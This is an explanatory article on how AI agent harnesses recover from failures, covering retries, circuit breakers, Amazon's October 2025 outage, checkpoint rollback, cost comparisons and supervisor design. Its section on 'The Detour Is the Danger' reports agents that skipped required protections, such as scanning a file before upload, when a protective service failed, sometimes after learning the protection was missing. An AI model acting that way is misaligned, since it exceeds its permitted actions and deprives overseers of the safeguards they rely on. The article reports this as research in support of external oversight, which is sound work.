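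Robots face the same problem, but they also have to account for travel time and battery charge. Suppose four warehouse robots each have 20 shelves to inspect at three minutes a shelf, and one breaks down halfway through. If the other three share its ten remaining shelves, they finish 9 to 12 minutes late, plus travel time. If one robot takes all ten, it finishes at least 30 minutes late. If each robot has enough charge for only two extra shelves, somebody has to decide which four shelves to leave unchecked.

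Robot teams can also reassign work without a dispatcher. In ALLIANCE, a control system that Lynne Parker published in 1998, each robot broadcasts what it is doing. While a task makes no progress, a value called impatience rises in the other robots until one of them takes over the task. A second value, acquiescence, makes a robot give up a task that it has worked on for too long. In laboratory trials, small robots cleaning up a mock hazardous waste spill took over the tasks of a robot that Parker had removed. Setting how fast impatience rises involves the same compromise as setting the length of a lease. A fast rise may lead two robots to attempt the same task, while a slow one leaves a stalled task waiting longer.

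### Overload that outlasts its cause

Retries add work just when capacity is short. Google describes a web service with three layers of software between the user and a database. Each layer makes up to three retries after its first attempt, so it can send four requests for every one it receives.

Attempts on the database = 4 × 4 × 4 = 64

Agent software can easily have three such layers too. The bank's code library may retry a failed request, the harness may retry the tool call, and the model may then call the tool again. If only one layer retried, the maximum would be four.

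An overload of this kind can continue after its original cause has gone. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gives a common framework for these events. It calls a lightly loaded system stable because the system recovers from a temporary overload without help. A busier system may work equally well on an ordinary day but be vulnerable, because a temporary overload can start a feedback loop that keeps it overloaded.

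Suppose a payment gateway can handle 100 requests per second and normally receives 80. A fault cuts its capacity to 40 for one minute, and at least 2,400 requests pile up. When full capacity returns, a new request has to wait at least 24 seconds, but the agents give up after 10 and try again. With three retries per request, the gateway receives up to 320 requests per second. It keeps processing requests whose senders have stopped waiting, so hardly any agent receives a reply in time, even though the fault is over.

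In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports and studied 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of them. The researchers also derived a limit below which a system always recovers once the trigger is gone.

Safe load = normal capacity / (L × D)

Here L is the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the load, and D is the largest factor by which it can reduce capacity. With up to three retries and no loss of capacity, the gateway is certain to recover only if its normal load is below 25 requests per second. If retries could multiply the load 64 times, the limit would be about 1.6 requests per second. Leaving three quarters of capacity idle would be too expensive for most companies, so they run in the vulnerable range. Huang and colleagues note that operators choose this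 for its efficiency.

Limiting the feedback takes fewer resources. A retry budget caps the total number of retries, however many requests fail. If retries may add at most 10% to the gateway's load, L is 1.1 and the safe load rises to about 91, so the gateway recovers from its one-minute fault unaided. Google suggests, for example, 60 retries per minute for each server process. It also recommends waiting longer after each failure and randomizing the wait so that senders don't all retry at once. Requests that will fail every time, such as a payment to an account that doesn't exist, shouldn't be retried at all.

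Once the feedback loop has started, the usual remedy is load shedding, or refusing some work so that the rest succeeds. Operators reduced the load directly in more than 55% of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied. The cut often has to be drastic. In an example from Google, a service begins to crash at 11,000 requests per second, and reducing the load to 9,000 doesn't help because most of its servers are already down. If only 10% are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000. For the invoice agents, load shedding could mean postponing until tomorrow every invoice that isn't due this week.

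### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops an agent from calling a service that keeps failing. While the breaker is closed, calls go through and the harness counts the failures. After too many failures, the breaker opens and the harness rejects every call immediately, without contacting the service. After a set time, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a test call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes; otherwise it reopens and the wait restarts.

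AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, a guide for developers of agents, suggests opening the circuit breaker when half of all calls in 60 seconds fail or after five timeouts in a row, then testing the service every 30 seconds. It also advises keeping the breaker's state where every agent can read it. If ten agents making payments each had their own breaker, the company could have 50 payments with unknown outcomes before the last breaker opened. A shared breaker would limit this to about five, plus any payments already in progress.

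An open breaker doesn't settle those five payments. In the half-open state, the test call can be one of them, sent again with its original key. Sending the blocked work to a second bank in the meantime is risky, because that bank may receive more requests than it can handle and has no record of the first bank's keys.

### Amazon's outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, faults in Amazon's automatic recovery systems disrupted many online services for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outdated software worker, an overload that outlasted its cause, and a failover system that removed healthy equipment. Amazon wrote this account itself, but it is detailed and attributes the disruption to Amazon's own automation.

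The trouble began with the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. One program regularly wrote a new plan listing the addresses, and three independent workers applied the plans. Each worker checked that its plan was newer than the last one applied, but only before it started. One worker fell far behind. A second worker applied a newer plan, but just as it started to delete old ones, the slow worker overwrote the new plan with its own much older one. The second worker then deleted the older plan as outdated, which removed every address for the database in the Northern Virginia region.

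The paused client in Kleppmann's article fails in the same way. The address system would have rejected the old plan if it had compared plan numbers at every write, as a service with fencing tokens does.

Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 am Pacific time, but customers still couldn't start new virtual machines. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers holds a lease on each one, and many leases had run out while the database was unreachable. The system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established procedure for it. After trying several other fixes, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 and restarted selected machines to clear their queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again, three hours after engineers had repaired the original fault.

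New machines then went into service before their network settings had reached them. The health checks for the load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, alternated between failing and passing even where the equipment was sound, so the system kept removing healthy servers and putting them back. This overloaded the health checks, and automatic failover took more capacity out of use. At 9:36 engineers switched off the failover, and the available healthy equipment returned to service.

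AWS has since announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. A dispatcher for invoice agents could use a similar rule and replace at most two of its ten agents per hour without a person's approval. If eight agents seem to fail at once, the most likely cause is something they share, such as the bank connection or the monitor, and replacing the agents won't fix that.

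Load tests may miss these weaknesses because the feedback starts only under particular combinations of load and trigger. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining queueing models, simulators and emulated services to predict when a service is vulnerable.

### A replacement with the same fault

The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, carried two identical navigation units running the same software. The backup unit shut down when its software tried to convert a number that was too large, and the main unit shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second later. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. The second unit would have helped if a wire had broken in the first, but it couldn't protect against a software error that both units shared.

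A replacement invoice agent often runs the same model with the same instructions as the agent that failed, and it receives that agent's notes, including any wrong account number. Suppose an agent fails on 10% of invoices. If failures were independent, a replacement would succeed on 90% of the invoices it took over. But if 70% of failures come from a cause that both agents share, the replacement fails on that 70% and on a tenth of the remaining 30%, so it succeeds on only 27%.

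The shared fraction is plausibly high, because a replacement would probably inherit the kinds of faulty plans, task descriptions or stopping rules that caused most of the failed runs Wang and colleagues traced.

Some experiments with groups of agents look much more encouraging. *ResMAS* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 randomly connected groups whose members discussed chess questions over several rounds. In each round, every agent had a fixed chance of giving a random answer, which the researchers raised from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 points. The groups stayed much more accurate than a single agent, and adding agents or connections generally improved accuracy. But the failures were independent and random. Random wrong answers seldom agree, so the right answer stands out, whereas agents with the same corrupted notes tend to agree on a wrong answer.

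*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) describes a harder test, with between one and six malicious members in networks of seven. Traditional agents tolerated at most two or three before accuracy fell to zero, but groups of language-model agents still performed well with six. This is surprising because classical methods of reaching agreement work only if less than a third of the group is malicious. A likely explanation is that a language model can often judge an answer on its merits, so one honest agent doesn't have to follow the majority. This ability doesn't help when a bank confirmation is lost, because the agents can't work out whether the money has left without asking the bank.

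Access to separate evidence matters more than the number of agents, at least when information has gone missing. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced faults, including lost, delayed and altered messages, into the communication between agents in more than 29,000 runs, covering 100 tasks and three ways of organising the group. In the flat arrangement, where later agents could often obtain the evidence by another path, 53.0% of faulted runs succeeded, compared with 3.3% in a chain and 3.2% in a hierarchy.

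Changing to the flat arrangement recovered 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed cases, while changing the language model recovered 0.2% to 4.5% of the same cases. Recovering the evidence also failed when a fault had reached every path to it. Changing the model would probably work better against reasoning errors, but this experiment did not disrupt the agents' reasoning.

Connections between agents can also spread errors. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, cites the study MedSentry, in which groups of agents that shared one pool of information were the most vulnerable to spreading errors. Decentralised groups in the study absorbed local errors before they spread.

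A good handover therefore separates evidence from conclusions. The replacement invoice agent should receive the original invoice, the approval and the log of requests, and read the supplier's account number from a source that the first agent couldn't edit. The first agent's summary can be included, marked as unconfirmed. Rereading the evidence takes a few minutes per invoice, a small delay compared with the harm of a second payment to the wrong account.

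### More computation for the same task

A harness can give a task more resources instead of moving it to another agent. It may let the model reason for longer, run several attempts in parallel, or allow twice as many steps. This takes capacity from other tasks. If the ten agents at 85% utilisation gave three extra attempts to every tenth invoice, their total work would rise by 30% and their utilisation to about 110%, a greater overload than losing two agents would cause.

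Extra attempts help when failures are partly a matter of chance. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose 100 invoices have failed. Half failed by chance, and each new attempt at these has a 50% chance of success. The other half failed because of a wrong entry in the notes, so no attempt based on those notes can succeed. Retrying every invoice four times completes about 47 of the 100. Four more rounds complete only about three others, because the wrong entry affects almost all the invoices still unfinished. By then the company would do better to check the notes than to keep retrying.

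The formula also assumes that something can recognise the successful attempt. Tests can often do this for code, but many invoices have no such test, so harnesses sometimes take a majority vote among the answers. This works only if the right answer is more likely than the wrong one. Suppose a model reads a smudged account number correctly 60% of the time and makes the same mistake whenever it is wrong. A vote among eleven independent readings is then correct about 75% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the same vote is correct about 25% of the time, so the extra computation makes the wrong answer more likely and also makes it look better supported.

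Longer reasoning can correct an arithmetic error, but it can't supply a fact missing from the agent's notes. Before starting another attempt, the harness can check whether anything relevant has changed since the last one, such as the evidence, the tool or the instructions. A second attempt without any change is reasonable after a brief network fault or a random error. If it fails in the same way, calling the supplier will probably achieve more than a third attempt.

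## Choosing a response

When a payment request goes unanswered, a company can roll back, freeze or downgrade its invoice agent, or give the invoice to someone else. It should first rule out any response that breaks a rule that allows no exceptions, such as a ban on payments without approval, and then choose the remaining response with the lowest expected cost.

Expected cost = direct cost + lost service + sum of (probability of each diagnosis × harm if that diagnosis is true)

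The last term is the harm a response does when the diagnosis behind it is wrong, counting only what the company can't get back. If a supplier refunds a duplicate payment in full, the company loses some staff time, but if the supplier is bankrupt, the company may lose nearly the whole sum.

### The invoice example in dollars

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the bank made the payment before the timeout, and that each duplicate payment costs the company 2,000 dollars on average after refunds. Freezing the invoice until a clerk phones the bank costs 85 dollars in staff time and delay. A read-only query to the bank costs 5 dollars and settles 90% of cases, and the clerk handles the rest.

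| Response | Calculation | Expected cost (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back and pay again without checking | 0.70 × 2,000 | 1,400 |
| Freeze until a clerk has checked | 85 | 85 |
| Query the bank, then ask the clerk if necessary | 5 + 0.10 × 85 | 13.50 |

Blind rollback takes the least effort but is by far the most expensive. It costs less than freezing only if the chance of an earlier payment is below 4.25%, because 4.25% of 2,000 dollars is 85 dollars. It costs less than the query only if that chance is below 0.7%. The ranking is the same whether the chance is 50% or 90%, so the company doesn't need to know which is correct.

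A working idempotency key reverses the ranking, because the harness can then roll the agent back and safely resend the request. If the key fails to block a duplicate once in a thousand times, the expected harm is 0.70 × 0.001 × 2,000, or 1.40 dollars, which is less than the cost of the query. Resending remains the cheapest choice as long as the key fails less than about 1% of the time. If the model writes a new key after the restore, the expected harm returns to 1,400 dollars.

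The query can also return a wrong answer, because the bank may report no payment while a transfer is still in progress. If the agent then pays again without a key, the error costs 2,000 dollars. The query would still be cheaper than freezing as long as this happened in fewer than about 3.6% of cases.

Lost service matters more as the due date approaches. Suppose the clerk can't reach the bank in time, and a missed payment would delay a delivery and cost 3,000 dollars. With a 30% chance that the supplier hasn't been paid, freezing now has an expected cost of 85 + 0.30 × 3,000, or 985 dollars. That is still less than the expected cost of blind rollback, in which the agent pays again without checking. Blind rollback would be cheaper only if the delay cost more than about 4,400 dollars.

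Expected cost is a poor guide when one outcome could ruin the company. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5 million dollars has the same expected cost as a certain loss of 5,000 dollars, but a company with 1 million dollars in the bank could survive only the smaller loss. It should therefore prohibit responses that carry a risk of ruin, however low their expected cost.

### Permission before cost

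The company also shouldn't treat skipping a required approval as a drawback to weigh against other factors, because a sufficiently urgent invoice could then outweigh it. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, applies this principle to agents that change their own prompts or tools. The framework rejects any change that breaks a mandatory rule, however well the change performs on tasks. Lonkar hasn't tested it on a real agent, but the same order of decisions suits recovery, where the company can rule out responses that break mandatory rules before comparing the rest.

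Agents don't reliably keep to this order themselves. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models twelve kinds of task that each required a protective step, such as scanning a file before uploading it or copying it before editing. They then made the service needed for that step fail and recorded what the agents did.

In 41 of 249 runs with such a fault, the agent performed the sensitive action without the protection. When faults occurred at random, this happened in 9 of 247 runs, partly because fewer of those faults affected the protective service. In 39 of these 50 runs the agent still completed its task, so a test of the final result would have missed the problem.

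The agent also skipped a required protection in a third of the runs without any injected fault, so failures were not the only cause. The rates may be lower today, because none of the seven models is among the strongest current ones.

Clearer information didn't reliably help. In a second experiment with four models, some agents could check a signed statement of whether the protection was in place. In 68 runs, the agent learned from this check that the protection was not in place and still carried on with the unprotected action. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, dropped the protection much more often when failures could repeat, in 20 of 36 runs when the service could fail three times compared with 7 of 36 when it could fail once.

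The invoice agent's harness should therefore remove forbidden responses before the agent compares the others. If the service that checks suppliers' account numbers is down, "pay without checking the account number" shouldn't be an option.

### When only computation is at stake

Many tasks take place in a sandbox where repeating an action harms nobody, so the main drawback is the extra computation. Panigrahy and colleagues compared the energy that agents used after temporary failures and derived a condition for choosing between restarting and resuming.

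Let S be the energy spent before the failure and E the energy of a complete new run. A resumed agent ideally needs only E − S to finish, but it often uses some extra energy, Δ. If restarting succeeds with probability p_R and resuming with probability p_K, restarting uses less energy per correct result when:

(S + E) / p_R < (E + Δ) / p_K

If restarting and resuming are equally likely to succeed, this reduces to S < Δ, so restarting saves energy only if the resumed agent would waste more than the agent spent before the failure. The more likely restarting is to succeed, the more work is worth discarding.

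In the main experiment, that amount was at least 400 joules after early failures, when agents had spent only 160 to 270, so restarting was better. After late failures, it was at most 400 joules and agents had already spent 670 to 760, so resuming was better.

The researchers also tested a rule for choosing the response at the moment of failure, based on the type of failure and the number of calls already made. On new tasks, the rule used 7.6% less energy per correct result than always resuming and 22% less than always restarting. But it chose rollback in 98 of 111 cases, and its 3.2% advantage over always rolling back was within the variation between tasks. A good default may therefore do almost as well as choosing case by case, provided the harness can restore every tool the agent has used.

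### Combining responses and knowing when to escalate

The 13.50 dollars in the invoice example covers two responses in sequence, a query and then a clerk. Adding a third response can lower the cost further. Suppose a second query, sent ten minutes later, costs 8 dollars, mostly from the delay, and settles half of the cases that the first query left open.

5 + 0.10 × (8 + 0.50 × 85) = 10.05 dollars

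Another attempt is worthwhile only if it costs less than it is expected to save, which is its chance of settling the case multiplied by the cost of the next response. If a query costs $8 and the clerk costs $85, the query must have more than a 9.4% chance of settling the case. If two queries have already failed because the bank's system is down, a third probably has a lower chance than that, and the harness should call the clerk.

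Some designs fix the order of responses in advance. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) describes three levels of recovery: retry the step, patch it, or make a new plan. The software rejects a patch until the agent has retried the step, and rejects a new plan until it has tried patches. This stops an agent from abandoning a sound plan because of a brief network fault.

But for a payment without a key, the first level is the response listed at $1,400 in the table. A fixed order is safe only if every early step is harmless when the diagnosis is wrong. It can also waste time on errors that retrying can't fix.

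*Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) gives the harness more freedom. The harness can choose among eight actions, including retrying, switching tools, replanning, reducing service, asking a human for help and terminating. Four budgets limit the number of recovery attempts, the time, the cost and the depth of recovery. The budgets also rule out any recovery whose expected cost exceeds its expected benefit. An agent that has used up its attempts can't try again, even if the expected cost of another attempt is low.

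Because a freeze requires less information than a rollback or a replacement, and many alarms are false, it makes sense to start with a narrow, reversible freeze and investigate during the pause.

For the invoice agent, this means freezing one invoice first and switching to read-only mode only if more payments time out. If the agent's notes turn out to be wrong, the harness can restore an older checkpoint or hand the affected invoices to a clerk.

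### A supported place to resume

After choosing rollback, a supervisor must still pick a checkpoint and decide what the agent may do from there. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) sets out a contract for these decisions. The contract can be part of an existing checkpoint manager or workflow program and doesn't require a particular design.

The contract distinguishes the newest checkpoint from the newest one that current evidence supports. Suppose the invoice agent saves a checkpoint at 10:00, after a clerk has confirmed a supplier's account number by phone. At 10:20 it saves another with a new number copied from an email, and that number then fails a check. If the agent crashes at 10:30, the newest checkpoint is from 10:20, but the newest supported one is from 10:00.

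A checkpoint can also become invalid later. If the manager's approval expires at 10:25, it may no longer be valid to pay from a checkpoint that relies on that approval. The supervisor therefore has to assess the evidence when the failure occurs instead of permanently labelling a checkpoint as safe.

Permission applies to a starting point and an action together. The agent may be able to draft a new payment safely from the 10:00 checkpoint, but it must not send another payment from there while the outcome of an earlier one is unknown. A rule that approved checkpoints and actions separately could allow the second payment by mistake.

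The contract requires the agent to refuse, by stopping or asking for help, if no checkpoint has enough support or no safe action is available from any supported checkpoint. Zhang and Liu also require tests in which refusing is wrong, because a system that always stopped would otherwise pass every safety test without recovering any work.

Finally, the contract limits repeated recovery. The count of attempts must stay outside the checkpoint, or each rollback would reset it and an agent with a limit of three attempts could retry forever.

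The tests were small and tightly controlled. In 4 scripted cases and 20 cases with documents written by a language model, the rules excluded the newest checkpoint. A system that always restored the newest checkpoint chose the excluded version all 24 times, while one that followed the contract chose the permitted version each time. Both systems then repaired the work, and all 48 runs passed the final check, so someone looking only at the finished document could not have told which system had broken the rules.

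A separate test measured the work saved by restoring a checkpoint. When a failure occurred at step 2, 4 or 8, starting again added 2, 4 or 8 action attempts, respectively. Restoring a checkpoint from just before the failure added one in each case. The two systems that restored checkpoints saved the same amount of work, so the contract didn't make recovery faster.

Zhang and Liu also tested refusals in 18 matched cases, running each one twice. The system continued in all 12 runs where the rules required it to continue and refused in all 24 where they required it to refuse. These results show that the software followed its rules, but not whether the rules were right. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, tested the parts separately, and did not compare the system with a commercial workflow system that already has similar checks.

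In a further test, the researchers replaced a component with one that widened the list of permitted actions. The new component's record of the run was consistent with its altered list, so a check against that list found nothing wrong. A check against a copy that the calling program had saved beforehand exposed the change, but only after the forbidden action had taken effect. An independent copy of the list therefore helps an audit but doesn't replace blocking forbidden actions.

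### Detection without recovery

A permitted response may still be unlikely to work. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) tested this with a simple agent that searched for evidence to answer questions. Each of the 120 runs lasted 30 steps. From step 5 onward, the search tool returned results for a query from a different question, so the agent received real passages on the wrong subject.

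A monitor compared the evidence the agent expected with the evidence it received and raised an alarm when the average difference over three steps became unusually large. The controller could then use a fallback for the search tool, reduce the influence of new evidence on the agent's state, or partly roll back that state. In an ablation study, Or also ran the experiment with one of these remedies removed at a time.

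| Version | Runs with an alarm | Detected runs that recovered | Average steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three remedies | 79% | 3% | 4.0 |
| No rollback | 100% | 11% | 9.6 |
| No limit on new evidence | 100% | 19% | 4.0 |
| No tool fallback | 78% | 0% | None recovered |

With all three remedies, the controller detected the problem in about 95 runs and recovered in about three of them. Without the tool fallback it never recovered, which makes sense because the tool was causing the problem and changing the agent's state did not change the tool.

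Recovery was more common without rollback but took more than twice as long. Rollback may make recovery less common because returning to an earlier state leaves the agent just as surprised by the next wrong passage. Or's discussion describes rollback as making recovery more frequent, which contradicts the results. The full version recovered only about three times, so its average of four steps is weak evidence of its speed.

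The study also defined "recovery" narrowly, as the difference between expected and received evidence falling back below a threshold, whether or not the agent had answered correctly. An agent that accepts the wrong subject will eventually come to expect the evidence it receives. This may be one reason why recovery was most common when nothing limited the influence of new evidence.

The experiment covered one type of task, and the fault never went away in the runs in the table, so its percentages can't be used to predict how often invoice agents would recover from a brief bank outage. They still show why the probability of success belongs in the cost calculation. If an automatic recovery had only a 3% chance of avoiding the 85-dollar cost of using a clerk, it would be worth trying only if it cost less than 2.55 dollars.

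### Six interventions and what they leave out

A supervisor also needs a suitable set of responses. Tallam's five-plane architecture makes one central decision about each action and enforces it through controls on the network, identities, computers and data. It offers six interventions between allowing an action outright and denying it.

| Intervention | What happens | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
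| Pause | The agent waits for a condition or a time limit | It waits while the harness rechecks an approval |
| Escalate | A person or a system with more authority decides | A manager reviews an unusual payment |
| Narrow | The agent continues with fewer permissions | It can pay only this supplier |
| Modify | The supervisor rewrites the action before it takes effect | The harness corrects the payment reference |
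| Defer | The action waits for a condition, with a new decision at the deadline | A payment waits for the bank's status report |
| Rollback | The supervisor restores a checkpoint and runs compensating actions | The harness restores the ledger and requests a refund |

Tallam's definitions of pause and defer differ in what happens when time runs out. A paused agent resumes when its time limit expires, even if the condition it was waiting for hasn't been met. That would be dangerous after a lost payment confirmation, because the agent would have no more information than before. A deferred action gets a new decision at its deadline, which could be to call a clerk.

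Tallam argues that the six interventions cover every policy decision needed to supervise an agent in production. He says the argument rests on patterns found in existing systems and security research and is not a formal proof.

A supervisor with only these six interventions could restrain a broken agent but couldn't reassign its work to another agent, which is a clear gap. The supervisor can escalate a decision to another agent, but that agent replies with one of the same six interventions, and the work stays with the broken agent. Modifying a tool call could redirect a single request, but it wouldn't hand over the invoice and its payment log or confirm that the broken agent had stopped.

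Tallam's architecture also doesn't include switching to a simpler controller as an intervention, because Tallam deliberately leaves the model's behaviour outside it. Its rollback combines restoring a checkpoint with compensation, but a company may want only the compensation. If the agent has paid twice but its notes are otherwise correct, the company needs a refund and has no reason to restore an older version of the notes.

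The six interventions seem more convincing as ways to handle a proposed action than as a full list of responses to a failed agent. A developer who adopted them would still need a dispatcher to transfer work.

Under the architecture, developers also classify actions in advance as fully, partly or not at all compensable, and require explicit authorisation for the last group. This is useful for any method of choosing a response, because a supervisor has little time to check whether an action can be undone once it is about to happen.

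### Who should decide

The argument for letting the agent choose is that it already has the conversation, the files it has read and the results of its earlier attempts, and can act on them within seconds. In the AgentRewind experiments, agents that chose their own checkpoints did best, while having a second model review every action nearly halved GPT-5.4's success rate. Outside supervision can therefore seriously harm ordinary work.

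The belief that caused a failure may also determine how the agent responds to it. If an agent paying an invoice is sure that the bank never received its request, paying again will seem reasonable to it. An external supervisor can check the bank's records without starting from that belief, but it loses this independence if it reads only the agent's summary.

Separate permissions are a second advantage. The supervisor should have its own login for lifting freezes, raising payment limits and deleting checkpoints, and keep its rules where the agent can't edit them.

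Qin and colleagues, who work on robots, argue that a separate control layer is practical because engineers can test it on its own and give it different rules for a simulation and a room with people in it, without retraining the agent. In their simulations, 90.7% of recoveries succeeded while complying fully with those rules. A real robot could do worse, because its recovery may involve a dropped object or an injured person, which a simulated reset doesn't.

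Ma and colleagues tested how an external supervisor affects safety and task completion. Their system, ARGUS, keeps a list of required protections outside the agent. Just before a sensitive action takes effect, ARGUS checks it using evidence tied to the current version of the file or the current authorisation. The agent may use a different tool to provide a protection, such as an ordinary file copy when the backup service is down.

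In 864 planned runs with four models, agents broke a protection rule 97 times without this check and never with it. This is expected when every sensitive action has to go through the check, but the check would not protect against a tool that bypassed it.

Blocking unsafe actions without explanation left many tasks unfinished. After failures of the protective service, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks when the system only blocked unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 when the system also explained which protection was missing and suggested a permitted way to provide it. DeepSeek Flash improved from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35, while other models gained little. The agents had the same recovery tools in both versions, so the gains came from the explanation.

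These results support dividing the decision between the agent and the supervisor. The agent can propose a response, since it often has the best idea of what went wrong. The supervisor checks whether the response is permitted and either approves it or explains what is missing. Within a sandbox, the agent could roll back its own files without asking, up to a fixed number of attempts. The supervisor should have the final say on payments, except for large or irreversible ones, which a person should decide.

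For emergencies, people have to choose the response in advance. A car that has to brake can't wait for a remote worker, so its engineers decide months beforehand when a simple controller will take over, as in the Simplex design.

An external supervisor can also fail. If it crashes, the harness should block payments but still allow reading and status queries, so that some work can continue. The company's expected cost of relying on the supervisor should include its mistakes and the time clerks spend on its approval requests.

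### What EU law requires

The law limits the choice for some systems. The European Union's AI Act places special duties on high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A button that kills a program halfway through a dangerous operation would probably not meet this requirement.

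Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It lets developers decide whether to achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Neither article specifies when to prefer rollback, freezing, downgrading or reallocation.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

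An agent that only pays approved supplier invoices is probably not high-risk under the Act, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include routine payments. Cars and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, and Articles 14 and 15 don't apply to them directly.
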